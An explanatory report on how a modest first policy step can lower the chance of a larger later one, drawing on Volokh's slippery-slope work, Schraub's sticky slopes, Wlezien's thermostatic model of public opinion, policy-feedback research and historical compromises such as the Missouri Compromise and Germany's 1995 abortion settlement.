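# When a first policy step reduces pressure for the next: satisfied demand, compromise, pressure valves, bright lines and backlash

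## What it means for a first step to reduce pressure for the next

Political change often happens in steps. A government may require gun registration years before it considers confiscation, and a state may outlaw discrimination against gay workers long before it allows same-sex marriage. The first step sometimes makes the second less likely. It may give enough people what they wanted, settle a quarrel, or anger opponents who then organize against anything further. People who favour the first step but oppose the second often worry about the opposite effect, a slippery slope, in which the first step makes the second more likely.

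In this report, 0 is the situation before any change, A is the modest change, and B is the larger change that may come later. The labels also fit decisions outside politics, such as which permissions to give an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and its permissions are the settings for which actions it may take without asking a person first. A user might begin with an agent that has to ask before every action (0), then let it edit files without asking (A), and later let it run any command without asking (B).

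### How A can lead to B

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which A, a decision that a person might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about B, which that person opposes. Because the definition rests on probability, A need not logically imply B, and B need not be a stronger version of A. A voter who sees a clear line between A and B may still have reason to fear A, since the next legislature may not stop at that line.

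Volokh's running example is gun registration (A) leading to gun confiscation (B), and he finds six possible routes between them. Registration might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state grants. It might look too small to be worth a fight, although a series of such measures could add up to something close to confiscation. Its passage might give gun-control groups political momentum. The burden of registering might put some people off buying guns, which would shrink the bloc of gun-owning voters. A register would also make confiscation cheaper, because officials would know whose homes to search. Finally, it could make those searches lawful. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars police from searching every house in a town for guns, but a registration record might give them probable cause to search a registered owner's home. Volokh finds only the last two routes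 fairly plausible for guns, and neither requires voters to change their minds about whether confiscation is right.

Volokh then concedes that A may make B less likely under some political conditions, and gives two examples. Registration might energize gun-rights groups and make them even more effective in fighting broader controls. Or it might prove ineffective or unduly intrusive and make some voters who had favoured gun control more sceptical of it in general. He takes the point no further, since his article is about how A leads to B. In the first example, the people who want confiscation want it as much as before but meet stiffer resistance, whereas in the second, fewer people want it.

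### Sticky slopes

Ten years later, the lawyer David Schraub named the reverse effect and discussed it at length in *Sticky Slopes* (2013). A sticky slope exists when a social movement with several goals achieves one and that victory makes another harder to achieve. Schraub too describes a status quo followed by A and then B. B may replace A, as marriage replaces civil unions, or exist alongside it, as a hate-crime law exists alongside a ban on employment discrimination.

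Volokh writes for someone who likes A but fears B, and who would be relieved to hear that A makes B less likely. Schraub has in mind movements that want both, so the same finding may give them a reason to delay A, oppose it, or ask for it in another form.

Schraub opens with two court rulings on same-sex marriage. California and Maryland had passed laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation (A), and each state's highest court then had to decide whether same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry (B). The California Supreme Court ruled for the couples in *In re Marriage Cases* (2008) and cited the earlier laws in support. The majority wrote that the state's policies now recognized that gay people were entitled to equal respect and were fully capable of founding a family and raising children.

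A year earlier, Maryland's highest court, in *Conaway v. Deane* (2007), had used similar laws against same-sex couples. American courts examine a law more strictly when it disadvantages a "suspect class", and one mark of such a class is that its members lack the power to protect themselves through ordinary majority politics. The Maryland judges accepted that gay people had long been treated unequally. But they read the state's new protections in employment, housing, education and public accommodation as evidence of "an increasing political coming of age", and declined to apply stricter review. The couples lost, though the judges acknowledged the irony in a footnote.

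The contrast is a good illustration, but both halves are doubtful as evidence of cause and effect. The California majority denied that the couples' rights depended on the earlier statutes, which in its view only recognized an equality that gay people already had. Justice Baxter, dissenting in part, rejected that denial and called the majority's reasoning "legal jujitsu" that used the legislature's own laws against it. The Maryland judges had other reasons to refuse stricter review. Most courts that had faced the question had refused it, and the judges were unwilling to assume, on the evidence before them, that sexual orientation is immutable. They might well have ruled the same way if Maryland had passed no protective laws.

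Supporters of such laws had not foreseen the effect in either direction. A 1989 *Boston Globe* editorial, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Gay Rights Laws, Slippery Slopes, and a Constitutional Right to Same-Sex Civil Unions*, assured readers that an antidiscrimination bill would not put Massachusetts on a slippery slope towards gay marriage. But the Massachusetts marriage ruling later relied on gay-rights laws, as did Vermont's ruling on civil unions, according to *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, on the same blog. Much the same first step therefore helped the next one in some states and hindered it in Maryland. The difference was which legal question the judges chose to apply the earlier laws to, and few campaigners for an employment bill could have predicted that.

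Schraub sorts sticky slopes into four main groups:

- In a simple sticky slope, opponents who lost the fight over A reuse their arguments against B, and may rally more people with the memory of the defeat.
- A doctrinal sticky slope comes from a legal rule that ties protection to political weakness, as in Maryland, so that a group's gains in the legislature count against it in court.
- A "wrong argument" sticky slope arises when the reasoning that won A stands in the way of B, often because early advocates had put the most modest and least offensive case they could to sceptical judges.
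- In exhaustion and aversive sticky slopes, A uses up the political will for reform, or people point to their past support for A as proof that prejudice has nothing to do with their opposition to B.

Schraub warns that some people who cite a first step, A, as their reason for refusing the next step, B, would have refused B anyway. Citing A lets them avoid giving a reason the public would find less acceptable. Schraub calls these sticky slopes pretextual and thinks they are worth studying because they show how officials justify decisions and what they would rather leave unsaid. But a pretext does not change the chance of B. To tell a pretext from a cause, one has to ask whether the same judge or legislator would have refused B if A had never happened.

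### Comparing two chances

The effect of a first policy step, A, on a later step, B, is the difference between the chance of B if the government adopts A and the chance of B if the same government, at the same time, refuses A. These chances are *p* and *q*, respectively. If *p* is materially larger than *q*, there is a slippery slope. If *p* is smaller, some stabilizing mechanism is at work, meaning any process by which adopting A lowers the chance of B. If the two are equal, A makes no difference to B, however similar the two policies look.

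Three invented states, each deciding whether to register guns, show how far this comparison can depart from what an observer would see.

| Invented state | Chance of confiscation if it adopts registration (*p*) | Chance if it refuses (*q*) | Effect of registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on gun control | 70% | 80% | Lowers the chance by 10 points |
| Wary of gun control | 20% | 5% | Raises the chance by 15 points |
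| Divided | 30% | 30% | None |

Suppose the keen state adopts registration. Confiscation will probably follow, and commentators will call it a textbook slippery slope, even though registration made confiscation a little less likely. Now suppose the wary state adopts registration. Four times out of five nothing more happens, and the same commentators will say the fears were overblown, even though registration quadrupled the risk of confiscation. So we can't tell whether A made B more likely just from whether B followed.

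Confiscation of at least some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped to cause it. He wanted to build his article on case studies but used hypotheticals instead, because it is generally so hard to tell whether a later step would have happened without the first.

Comparing places that adopted A with places that refused it can mislead, because the two groups differed beforehand. Suppose there are a hundred keen states and a hundred reluctant ones. Adopting A lowers the chance of B from 60% to 50% in keen states and from 10% to 5% in reluctant ones. If 80 keen states and 20 reluctant ones adopt A, about 41 of the hundred adopters will go on to B (40 keen and one reluctant), compared with about 20 of the hundred refusers (12 keen and eight reluctant). A researcher who only counted cases would find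 B twice as common after A and wrongly conclude that A makes B more likely. To avoid this error, the researcher has to compare equally keen states or find a setting in which chance decided who adopted A.

The chance of B if A is refused, *q*, is also easy to mistake for the chance of B today. Volokh notes in a footnote that refusing A can itself bring about B, for instance if voters see A's opponents as obstinate and turn on them. In an invented example, the chance of B is 20% before the vote on A and stays at 20% if A passes, but rises to 35% if A is refused, because the refusal angers voters. Adopting A then leaves the chance of B 15 points lower than refusing it would, even though A has not reduced anyone's desire for B. An opponent of B who considers only what might follow from A will miss this and vote the wrong way.

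People ordinarily seem to attend mostly to *p*. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) describes earlier research in which whether people endorsed slippery slope arguments depended partly on how probable the steps seemed, and partly on how far the first action and the final consequence seemed to belong to the same category. Someone who reasons this way can be right about every step after A and still not know whether refusing A would be safer.

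### Demand and obstacles

A first step (A) can make the next step (B) less likely by weakening demand for B or by strengthening the obstacles to it. Pressure, in the strict sense, means only active demand, which is how many people want B and how hard they are willing to push for it. Obstacles include organized opponents, courts, constitutional rules, cost and practical difficulty. In one of Volokh's two gun examples, demand weakens because voters become disillusioned. In the other, the obstacles grow because gun-rights groups are newly energized.

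Satisfied demand and pressure valves both reduce demand for further change. With satisfied demand, people who wanted some change get it and do not want more. A pressure valve is a partial measure that makes people feel someone is dealing with the problem, whether or not the measure does much about it. Schraub gives the example of an environmental coalition that opposed the Waxman–Markey climate bill in 2009. The coalition feared that the president would sign the bill with great fanfare, the public would think the problem solved, and nobody would push Congress for the stronger steps still needed.

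Bright lines and entrenchment are obstacles to B that don't depend on persuading anyone that B is a bad idea. A bright line is a limit clear enough that anyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision, for example by writing it into a constitution. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right to own guns, even one that allowed some regulation, could free people to vote for small burdens on gun owners, because they would have less reason to fear that a ban would come next. Backlash, the opposition to B that arises or grows because of A, is also an obstacle, but a less dependable one because it lasts only as long as opponents stay angry and organized.

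Compromise is harder to classify. In a two-sided deal, each side gains something and gives something up. Volokh thinks this may prevent slippage because neither side looks like the clear winner, so B's supporters gain no momentum from A. That affects demand for B, but a deal may also create an obstacle by giving both sides something to lose if they reopen the question.

The same A can have several of these effects at once. A gun register removes an obstacle to confiscation by making it easier, but may add another by rousing gun-rights groups. Demand can also rise or fall. Schraub draws on research by the political scientist Devashree Gupta on the American movement against the death penalty, and notes that a victory may show that a group is effective and so worth supporting, may satisfy its more moderate members, or may suggest to outsiders that the group doesn't need their help. Comparing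 *p* and *q* measures the combined effect. Separating the effects requires evidence on demand, such as opinion polls, donations or protest turnout, as well as the fate of the bill.

The division matters most for how long A is likely to last. If people have stopped wanting B, removing an obstacle changes little, but if they still want it and only an obstacle prevents it, B can arrive as soon as someone removes the obstacle or finds a way around it. The Maryland ruling of 2007 was such an obstacle. It closed the route to same-sex marriage through the state's courts but left demand for it unchanged, and Maryland's voters approved it in a referendum in November 2012.

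## Satisfied demand: why support for more change can fall after a first step

If a first step satisfies the voters who hold the balance of power, they can stop further change. Volokh gives an example about street cameras.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to put police cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 30% want no cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive of the recordings (A), and 30% want cameras with both (B). A passes with 70% of the vote because the voters who want B also support it. When someone later proposes B, it fails with 30% because the voters who prefer A side with those who wanted no cameras.

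This works because the voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favourite position and likes others less the further they are from it. People who want no cameras would still rather have limited cameras than full surveillance, and people who want full surveillance would rather have limited cameras than none. The example also assumes that nobody's attitudes change between the two votes. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely under these conditions if voters are also rational and have unlimited time for politics, because a B that is unpopular today will be just as unpopular after A passes.

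The example shows that A is safe, but not that A makes B less likely. Suppose the town had refused A and then voted between B and no cameras. The result would depend on the second choice of the moderates, who make up 40% of voters. If moderates making up 25% of all voters prefer full surveillance to no cameras, B wins with 55%. Adopting A then prevents B, because it gives those moderates the cameras they wanted. But if most moderates prefer no cameras to full surveillance, B loses whether or not the town adopts A.

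### How the middle position can collapse

Volokh then drops the assumption of single-peaked preferences. Some voters think cameras cost too much, but would want full use of them once the town had paid. Their first choice is no cameras, their second is full surveillance and their last is limited cameras. Volokh calls these preferences multi-peaked, since the voters prefer either extreme to the middle. He also raises the support needed for any change to 55%, to allow for vetoes, second chambers and the general advantage of the status quo.

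| Voters | Share | Order of preference | Replace 0 with B? | Replace 0 with A? | Replace A with B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 26% | 0, A, B | No | No | No |
| Cost-conscious | 18% | 0, B, A | No | No | Yes |
| Moderates | 14% | A, 0, B | No | Yes | No |
| Enthusiasts | 42% | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total in favour** | | | **42%** | **56%** | **60%** |

At the start, only the enthusiasts would vote for B, so it fails with 42%. Moderates and enthusiasts then pass A with 56%. Once the cameras are up, the cost-conscious voters switch to supporting B. They opposed it when it meant buying cameras, but the town now owns the cameras and the choice is between limited and fuller use of them. Their 18% and the enthusiasts' 42% pass B with 60%.

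The share of voters willing to block B has fallen from 58% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The moderates, whose 14% was decisive in passing A, end up with the outcome they like least. They would have done better to vote against A, even though it was their first choice. Volokh advises people in their position to ask how much of the coalition against B will start backing B once A is in place.

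Once the town has paid for the cameras, the cost-conscious voters have little reason to vote for removal, because they objected to the price and taking the cameras down would not refund it. The table does not account for this, so taken literally it implies that the town could also vote to go back, since 58% rank no cameras above full surveillance.

Sunk costs are only one source of multi-peaked preferences. Volokh's other example is a barely enforced marijuana ban (A) that might lead to a ban with intrusive searches and strict penalties (B). Twenty percent of voters would prefer marijuana to stay legal, but think a law that people flout is worse than a strictly enforced one. Strict enforcement gets only 50% of the vote at first and fails. The mild ban passes with 60%, and strict enforcement then passes with 60% too. In this case voters can't reverse the change, since only half of them would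 vote to legalize marijuana again.

In both examples A is an awkward place to stop, because the town has paid for equipment it is not fully using, or the state has a law it is not fully enforcing. A first step is more likely to satisfy people if it works well by itself and does little to make B cheaper. Volokh notes that the moderates could keep limited cameras if the government could install a type that was very expensive to convert for full surveillance.

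Attitudes may also change between the votes. Some people oppose a school voucher scheme for all children (B) only because they expect officials to run it badly. They may come to support it if officials first run a small scheme (A) fairly well, or become more sceptical if the small scheme fails. The demand that remains after A therefore depends partly on how A turns out, which nobody knows when they vote on it.

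### The public as a thermostat

Many policies come in amounts, and then the question is how much people want. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. His model is

*R = P\* − P*

where *P* is the actual level of a policy, *P\** is the level the public prefers, and *R* is the public's relative preference, or how much more it wants than it has. A thermostatic response is a fall in *R* after *P* has gone up.

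Suppose a government spends $70 billion on defence and the public wants it to spend $100 billion, so *R* is $30 billion. A first step (A) raises spending to $90 billion, and *R* falls to $10 billion. At $100 billion, *R* would be zero. If the government then raised spending to $120 billion (B), *R* would be minus $20 billion, and the public would want cuts.

Wlezien takes *P\** to be the preference of the median voter, the person with as many voters wanting more as wanting less. If that voter wants a budget of $100 billion and chooses whichever option is closer, they will take $120 billion (B) over the status quo of $70 billion, but $90 billion (A) over $120 billion. A therefore defeats a B that would have beaten the status quo, just as limited cameras did when enough moderates preferred full surveillance to nothing.

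All of this depends on *P\** staying at $100 billion. Suppose the first $20 billion goes so well that the public now wants to spend $125 billion. *R* is then $35 billion, and demand is higher than before the first step. In general, A increases demand whenever it raises *P\** by more than it raises *P*. Even a smaller rise may be enough for B to win. If *P\** rises to only $110 billion, *R* falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, but the median voter's preferred spending is now closer to $120 billion than to $90 billion.

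### What the tests found

Surveys usually ask whether a government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, rather than how much it should spend. Wlezien subtracted the percentage of Americans who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and called the result net support. He compared yearly changes in net support with changes in the money Congress appropriated between 1977 and 1991. To allow for changes in the level of spending people preferred (*P\**), he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union when analysing defence and their expectations about the economy when analysing social programmes.

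For defence, each 1% increase in appropriations lowered net support for more spending by 2.7 points. The estimate uses only 15 yearly observations, but it barely changed when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases. A 1% rise in total social appropriations, which covered cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, lowered net support by only 0.18 points. People mostly did not respond to what Congress appropriated for a particular social programme, though welfare was a partial exception. Wlezien found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

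Net support can fall like this even if nobody has changed their view of the right level of spending. A person who has always wanted a $100 billion budget will answer "too little" at $90 billion and "about right" at $100 billion. Their demand has been satisfied, but they will want more again if spending is cut or their preferred level rises.

Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, looked for the same pattern in the United States, Britain and Canada, using money spent rather than money appropriated. A 3.3% increase in American defence spending lowered net support by 2.1 points, while a 4% increase in Britain lowered it by 15 points. The British also responded clearly to spending on health and education, and less reliably to spending on roads. Canadians responded reliably to spending on welfare and the environment but not to spending on health, education or transport, and their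 response to defence spending appeared only when the researchers left a time trend out of the calculation. Canadians did respond to the overall level of social spending.

Soroka and Wlezien had expected this order because Britain then had a highly centralized government, while Canada divides responsibility between the federal government and the provinces. When several governments spend on the same thing, voters have a harder time knowing whether the total has gone up. Three countries are too few to test that explanation, and the data cover only 14 to 26 years for each, with some missing years filled in by interpolation.

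A broader comparison in Wlezien and Soroka (2012), *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, supports this explanation. It used surveys from 17 countries that asked about cuts in government spending in general, and scored the answers from −100 to 100. A rise in government spending of one percentage point of GDP lowered support for spending by 2.3 points in countries with little federalism, about 2 points in moderately federal countries, and 0.2 points in highly federal ones. The last figure could not be distinguished from zero. These estimates come from only 31 observations in 13 countries, so their direction is more trustworthy than their exact sizes. The strong American response on defence also fits the explanation, since the federal government alone is responsible for defence.

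*What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025), the most recent test, covers American social spending from 1976 to 2019. An extra $100 billion of total social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about 2 points in the same year. As in 1995, people responded mainly to total spending rather than to spending in each area, and there was no reliable response to education spending.

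Van Hauwaert and colleagues also found that net support for social spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, even when spending was the same. Wlezien had not found this in the earlier data. Some people may assume that a Democratic president is already spending more, or they may be reacting to laws and orders that don't show up in the budget figures. If they are assuming more spending, demand for B could fall without the government supplying any of A, and could recover when the other party takes office.

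### How long demand stays satisfied

In Wlezien's 1995 data, the amount of spending the public wanted grew by about 4% a year for defence and 8% for social programmes, after inflation. Van Hauwaert and colleagues likewise found that support for social spending rose with GDP. This kind of growth can offset the fall in demand that a thermostatic response would cause. Wlezien and Soroka (2019) noted in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* that American welfare spending has grown over the years, yet demand for still more has stayed roughly level. If people do respond thermostatically to welfare spending, something else must have been pushing demand up.

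If the spending the public wants grew by 4% a year, the effect of the first step in the defence example would quickly disappear. After A, the government spends $90 billion and the public wants $100 billion. Two years later the public wants $108 billion, and the median voter is closer to B, at $120 billion, than to A. After five years, *R* is about $32 billion, slightly more than before the first step.

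Without A, *R* would have reached about $52 billion by then. A still keeps demand $20 billion lower, but that is no longer enough to stop B, so satisfied demand in this example delays B by a year or two. An observer who only compared demand before and after A might miss this effect and conclude that A had satisfied nobody.

Lower public support slows further change only if governments respond to it. In the 17-country data, Wlezien and Soroka found that each additional point of support for spending was associated with 0.04 to 0.07 percentage points more growth in government spending the next year. They also estimated that, in countries with little federalism, a first step worth 1% of GDP would lower support by 2.3 points. Together, these estimates roughly imply that such a step would slow the next year's spending growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. This effect is small, and a government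 that badly wants B could easily override it.

### When people do not respond

A first step can satisfy people's demand for change only if they notice it. In Wlezien's study, Americans responded to appropriations, which get news coverage when Congress decides on them, but not separately to the money agencies later paid out. Soroka and Wlezien, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), said that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not only the best informed. A first step gives people no such signal if it is technical, little reported, or on a subject few of them care about.

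Whether a first step reduces support for more change also depends on the kind of issue. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) argues that the thermostat describes issues on which the political parties disagree. On issues of cultural change, it finds that opinion moves in one direction over the long term as society's values shift. Same-sex marriage looks like an issue of cultural change. Americans who came to accept gay couples in the 1990s and 2000s did not want fewer rights for them each time a state granted some, so campaigners had little reason to fear that an antidiscrimination law would reduce support for same-sex marriage.

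Nearly all the tests concern public spending, where A and B are amounts of the same thing and a survey can ask whether people want "more" or "less". Gun registration and confiscation differ in kind. Someone who wants fewer guns in circulation may get nothing they value from a register, in which case the thermostatic model gives no reason to expect their demand to fall. Separately, experiments in which a small measure displaces a large one raise the possibility that people relax even when the small measure achieves little.

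### Policies that build or lose their own support

In the thermostat model, *P\** changes for outside reasons, such as a foreign threat or a growing economy. Researchers who work on policy feedback study whether the policy itself changes what people want. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in the 1990s that welfare programmes are hard to cut because they create their own supporters. People who receive benefits have a material reason to defend them, and living with a programme may also change what people think government should do.

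Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi, in *Beyond Positive and Negative*, point out that researchers had been using "positive feedback" for two different effects. They call a policy self-reinforcing if it creates support for keeping it but not for expanding it, and accelerating if it also creates support for expanding it. A policy is self-undermining if it creates opposition to its own continuation, for example because it has unexpected costs.

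Self-reinforcing feedback is the best of the three for anyone who wants A but fears B, because the public grows attached to A and resists both repeal and expansion. With accelerating feedback, A raises *P\** and may lead to B. Self-undermining feedback makes B less likely but also puts A at risk, as with the gun register in Volokh's article, which was so intrusive that voters turned against gun control.

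A thermostatic fall in demand is easy to mistake for self-undermining feedback because in both cases fewer people ask for more. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the fall may only mean that people are content with the level a generous welfare state has reached. Scandinavian countries, for instance, have brought markets into some public services, often because citizens wanted more decentralized provision, but have not dismantled their welfare states.

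Busemeyer and colleagues also suggest that both processes may run at once, at different speeds. The public may react against a change within a year or two but become attached to it over decades, as people grow up with it. Their example is American opinion early in Trump's first term. Support for public spending was rising, as expected of a thermostatic public under a president trying to cut it. Supporters of Obama's health care law also outnumbered opponents for the first time since 2010, which Busemeyer and colleagues read as a sign of self-reinforcing feedback. This second change is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans were then trying to repeal the law, and a thermostatic public would have rallied to it for that reason alone.

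The wider evidence doesn't settle which kind of feedback to expect. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 578 estimates of how policies affect individuals' attitudes and political activity. More than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. The average standardized effect, where Larsen could calculate one, was 0.13, meaning that a one-standard-deviation difference in the policy went with a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation in the outcome. Social policies increased support for social policy more often than they reduced it, but many of the estimates showed no effect.

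Larsen's review left out studies of aggregate opinion, including those by Soroka and Wlezien, so its finding of mostly reinforcing effects is not evidence against the thermostatic model. Most of the studies it included surveyed people at a single point in time. Such studies can show that people in places with generous policies are more supportive, but not whether the policy or the support came first, or whether demand dipped soon after the policy began and recovered later. Researchers therefore know more about which kinds of feedback are possible than about when each occurs.

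The effects were larger on political participation than on general political attitudes. One study in the review found that the G.I. Bill, which paid for the education of American veterans after the Second World War, made veterans from poorer backgrounds more active in politics. A programme can therefore satisfy most of the public while making the people who want more of it better able to campaign.

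## Compromises that settle a dispute

Policy can stay at a first step (A) even when many people still want the next one (B), if A is part of a deal that neither side dares to reopen. Both sides have to make concessions, though, and many measures that politicians call compromises move policy in only one direction.

### What legislators learn from a win

In 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, which required a waiting period for handgun purchases. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, said the National Rifle Association had lost its stranglehold on Congress, and supporters expected more gun controls to follow. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*, Volokh asks how that could happen, since a proposal that lacked a majority the day before the vote should still lack one the day after.

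Volokh answers that legislators don't know how many votes they would lose by crossing the NRA, so they judge its strength by its recent results. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the gun-control movement is strong enough to unseat its opponents. A strong movement would get a modest bill passed 80% of the time, and a weak one 40%. If the bill passes, the legislator should raise the estimated chance that the movement is strong from 50% to 67%. If a few legislators make the same adjustment, B may pass even though none of them has changed their mind about guns. Volokh adds that activists and donors make similar judgments, because they would rather put their time and money into a close fight than one they expect to lose.

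If the gun control movement settles for a modest control instead of a strict one, legislators may still raise their estimate of its strength, because policy still moves only in its direction. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests pairing a new control with the relaxation of an old one. Congress might extend background checks to private sales and in return allow guns in more public places. If a deal like that is as likely to pass when the movement is strong as when it is weak, the legislator learns nothing about the movement's strength from its passage, and the estimate stays at 50%.

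Real deals are rarely so neutral. If the new control is sweeping and the relaxation trivial, people can see which side was stronger. Even a balanced deal blocks only one of the ways A can lead to B. For example, a gun register would make confiscation easier whatever gun owners received in exchange for it.

A compromise may also strengthen one side, even if neither looks like the winner when the deal passes. Suppose Congress legalizes marijuana sales but keeps a ban on advertising, so that each side gets something. Volokh, in another extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, expects the newly legal industry to attack the ban. Marijuana companies would have money for campaigns, employees who tend to share their views, and influence with legislators from the states that grow the crop.

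Volokh leaves open whether a later legislature would honour a two-sided deal. He wonders whether interest groups could make bargains that unorganized voters can't, since the groups are always present and deal with the same legislators year after year. But unless the constitution protects the bargain, the next majority can repeal it. His own account of momentum also gives some reason to doubt that the groups would keep their side, because the paid staff of a successful movement seldom stop campaigning after a victory. They are the people best placed to keep a promise not to ask for more, but their jobs depend on making new demands.

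### Losers who want company

In *Interest Groups and the Problem with Incrementalism* (2010), the law professor Saul Levmore gives a different reason why a partial measure may not settle a dispute. An interest group that has lost and now has to obey a regulation has a motive to see that its competitors obey it too, so it may come to support B even if it was among the strongest opponents of A.

Smoking bans are one of Volokh's examples. Suppose health campaigners have 40 votes in a legislature of 100, restaurant owners 35 and bar owners 25. A ban covering both restaurants and bars fails by 60 to 40. A ban covering only restaurants passes by 40 to 35, because the bar owners expect to gain customers from it and abstain. The restaurant owners then lose smokers to the bars and join the campaigners, and a ban on smoking in bars passes by 75 to 25. Like the cost-conscious voters in Volokh's camera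 example, the restaurant owners wanted no change, but they preferred the full change to half of it.

Levmore thinks the problem is most striking when the people who comply can't easily reverse what they have done. If a city lifts its smoking ban, a restaurant can put the ashtrays back, so its owner has some reason to campaign for repeal. But an office-block owner who has built a wheelchair ramp recovers nothing if the law changes, and can now gain only if rival buildings have to bear the same cost.

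Bar and restaurant owners in Massachusetts shifted in the direction Levmore's argument predicts, but not as far. After seventy municipalities, including Boston, had banned smoking in restaurants and bars, the president of the owners' trade alliance said it would neither oppose nor support a statewide ban. Reason's *Divide and Conquer* reported this as the bar owners giving up the fight. The alliance had only become neutral, but that still removed an organized opponent. The statewide ban took effect in 2004.

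Levmore considers compensating the businesses that a law regulates first, which might encourage an industry to defend itself as a whole. But it would also encourage groups to lobby for payments, and it is hard to decide which laws should require compensation, since almost any law can look like one step in a series. He instead favours having lawmakers disclose their full aims at the start and accept a moratorium on regulation beyond a stated limit. This raises Volokh's question again, because the remedy depends on later legislatures respecting the moratorium.

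### The Missouri Compromise, 1820–1854

In 1819 the United States had eleven slave states and eleven free states, so each side had equal votes in the Senate. Missouri applied to join as a slave state, which would have broken the tie. The House, where free states held more seats, voted to admit Missouri only if it phased slavery out, but the Senate rejected that condition.

Congress settled the matter in March 1820 by allowing Missouri to enter the Union as a slave state and Maine as a free state. In the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the land bought from France in 1803, it banned slavery north of latitude 36°30′. The House voted 90 to 87 to let Missouri keep slavery and, separately, 134 to 42 to ban it north of the line. Most northern members still opposed slavery in Missouri, and the first vote passed only because a few of them supported it.

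This was a two-sided deal in Volokh's sense. The Senate returned to a tie, with twelve slave states and twelve free states, and Congress kept the balance for nearly three decades by admitting slave and free states roughly in pairs. Enslaved people had no part in the deal, though it decided the course of their lives, and the fact that it lasted does not show that it was just.

The line covered only land that the country owned in 1820. Victory over Mexico added a huge territory in 1848, and Congress could not agree to extend the line across it. In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state, which ended the tie in the Senate. It let settlers in Utah and New Mexico decide about slavery. Four years later Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois wanted to organize the land west of Missouri and Iowa, all of it north of the line. He needed southern votes, and southern senators demanded an end to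 the ban on slavery there in exchange. The Kansas–Nebraska Act of May 1854 repealed the ban and let settlers there decide too.

The two sides received their gains at different times. Missouri became a state in 1821, and no later Congress could undo that. The North's main gain was a promise about land where few white settlers yet lived, and the promise mattered most when settlers were about to arrive. By then southern legislators already had their half of the bargain and had little to lose by withdrawing the promise. This case is therefore mixed evidence on Volokh's question. The statute lasted 34 years without constitutional protection, but an ordinary majority then repealed it.

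### Germany's abortion law since 1995

A settlement usually has to withstand pressure from each side for a different next step. In Germany, supporters of abortion rights wanted full legalization in early pregnancy, while their opponents wanted stronger legal protection for the unborn.

Reunification in 1990 left Germany with two incompatible abortion laws. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Reform of paragraph 218*, East Germany had allowed abortion up to 12 weeks since 1972. West Germany's 1976 reform kept it illegal in principle, with exceptions for circumstances such as rape, health risks and social hardship. In 1992 the Bundestag passed a law that relied on counselling instead of punishment. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this general approach in 1993 but struck down parts of the law, because the constitution obliges the state to protect unborn life.

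The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), Social Democrats (SPD) and liberal Free Democrats (FDP) reached a deal on a Monday in June 1995, and the Bundestag passed it that Thursday. *Plenarprotokoll 13/47* (1995), the transcript of the debate, shows what each side gained.

The Christian Democrats got a clause in the criminal code stating that counselling serves to protect unborn life and should encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy. Health insurers would pay only for abortions that the law treats as justified, such as those on medical grounds. In return, the party accepted that no doctor or official would judge the woman's reasons, and that the state would pay for abortions for women on low incomes. The Social Democrats and Free Democrats secured the woman's right to decide for herself, after counselling that must leave the outcome open and not lecture her. The Social Democrats gave up their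 preference for voluntary counselling and accepted wording that their negotiator, Inge Wettig-Danielmeier, called less balanced than they had wished.

Heinz Lanfermann, for the Free Democrats, said the deal had no winners or losers, but in the same speech he said that every element of the liberal plan could now become law. Maria Eichhorn, for the Christian Democrats, assured her colleagues that abortion remained a legal wrong, while Wettig-Danielmeier insisted that a woman who had an abortion after counselling did not break the law. Each speaker could claim to have won the main point, because the law exempted such abortions from punishment without declaring them justified. Volokh's account requires only that legislators see no clear winner, and this kind of ambiguity can produce that impression.

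Under the settlement, which still stands, a woman can have an abortion up to 12 weeks after conception if she first attends counselling and waits three days, and she pays for it herself if she can afford to. Wettig-Danielmeier had hoped for a solution that would give legal certainty for many years, though perhaps not for all time. In June 2026 the medical charity Ärzte der Welt was still lobbying to replace the rules, according to the Lobbyregister entry *Neuregelung §218 und Sicherstellung des Zugangs zu sicheren Schwangerschaftsabbrüchen* (2026).

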